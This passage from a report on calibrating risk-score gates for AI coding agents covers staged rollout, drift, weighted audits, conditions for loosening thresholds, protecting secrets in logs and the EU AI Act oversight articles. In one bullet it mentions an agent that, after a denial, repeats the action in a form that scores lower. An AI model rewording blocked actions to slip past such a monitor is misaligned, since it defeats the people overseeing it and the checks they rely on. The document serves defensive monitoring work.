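7. Release in stages, first in shadow mode and then to a small, randomly chosen group of users. OpenAI uses managed settings to test different Codex configurations by team, user group or environment. Random assignment gives a clearer comparison than teams that volunteer.
8. Watch for drift, which is a change in the actions or in what the scores mean.
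9. Keep a way back. The old model, prompt, correction and threshold should be stored as one package, because an old threshold can be wrong for new scores. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, the way back is to ask a person.

The unequal chances of selection cause a problem in step 6. At a threshold of 0.50, the gate allows the bottom and middle bands. The true false omission rate is 2.4%, but on average 4.3% of the reviewed actions from those bands are harmful, because the audit samples the middle band three times as heavily. The simple binomial test from Learn Then Test would use the inflated figure. For this threshold, the team needs either a test that accounts for the weights or a separate sample in which every allowed action has the same chance of selection.

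Some drift is visible without labels. With 100,000 actions a month, a rise from 5.0% to 5.5% in the share of actions in the top band is too large to be chance, unless many of those actions come from a few sessions. But the distribution of scores can stay the same while actions with a given score become more harmful. Only new harm labels can show that, so the audits have to continue after release.

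Security alerts can supply some of these labels sooner. At OpenAI, an AI agent compares alerts from employees' computers with the Codex logs, and the security team then separates expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from activity that needs a response. The team's conclusion could go into the audit record as a later finding. Actions that raise alerts are not a random sample, so these findings can reveal a problem but can't replace the audit.

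### When not to loosen the threshold

A team can tighten a threshold on weak evidence and reverse the change later, at the cost of extra interruptions. Loosening it can let through harm that nobody can reverse, so the team should hold off if any of the following is true:

- An audit or incident has found a severe harmful action that the gate allowed, and nobody has explained why it scored low.
- The case for loosening rests on users approving blocked actions. Those approvals may be mistakes, as in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.
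- Users catch fewer planted prompts than before. If their denial rate has also fallen, the cause may be inattention rather than safer actions.
- The agent, the classifier, its prompt or the available tools have changed since the last audit.
- After a denial, the agent often repeats the action in a form that gets a lower score.
- Calibration is good overall but poor for a tool that can do irreversible damage.
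- Records are missing, or experts have not yet resolved their disagreements about actions that the new threshold would allow.

An audit that finds no harm is not always enough either. If 800 of the 80,000 actions are harmful, there is still a 7% chance that the 267 bottom-band reviews will find no harm.

### Secrets, privacy and retention

A record detailed enough for an expert to judge is also valuable to a thief, because commands can contain passwords and tool output can contain customers' personal data. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes logging identifiers and hashes, without requiring that the user's raw text be kept. A hash can prove that a separately stored text is unchanged, but nobody can reconstruct the request from it, so a log of hashes alone can't be used for labelling or rescoring.

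Bindschaedler and colleagues offer a compromise that suits random audits. They store hashes in the main log and keep the full content elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each event. The team could then give its experts keys for the 500 sampled actions and leave the other 99,500 unreadable to them. The keys need careful handling, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch of events can read every event in it.

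The stored content should not contain passwords, even when it is encrypted. The gate can replace each password with a marker that names its type, such as "database password 1", and use the same marker wherever that password appears. An expert can still see that the agent read a password from one file and sent it to another server.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends setting access and retention according to what each role needs. An expert who labels actions does not need to know which employee approved them. Response times and planted prompts could also be used to monitor employees' performance, which would give employees a reason to behave differently when they suspect a test. After a recalibration cycle, the team can delete most of the content and keep the scores, labels, weights and versions. It could not then run a new classifier on the deleted content, so it may want to keep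 a small, carefully protected set of actions in full.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes logging and oversight duties on high-risk AI systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the areas in which a stand-alone system can count as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, employment, education and law enforcement. An agent that screens job applicants could therefore be high-risk, but a coding agent that deletes branches is not high-risk just because it is an agent. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices.

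Three articles bear directly on the audit record:

- Article 12, which the European Commission's *Article 12* page reproduces, requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. The article lists specific minimum fields, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification.
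- Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, override it, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. The rule that two people must separately verify a result again applies only to remote biometric identification, with some exceptions.
- Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* states that they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

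None of these articles requires a risk score, a random audit or calibration, but *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, treats drift detection as one way to carry out the monitoring that Article 12 is meant to support. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough to satisfy Article 12. It proposes also recording when a person exercised oversight and who made the final decision. This is the paper's own interpretation of the law, but the extra fields would help with calibration.

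The six-month minimum may be too short for calibration. If a leaked password first causes damage in the eighth month, a team that deleted the record after six months cannot correct the label on the action that leaked it.
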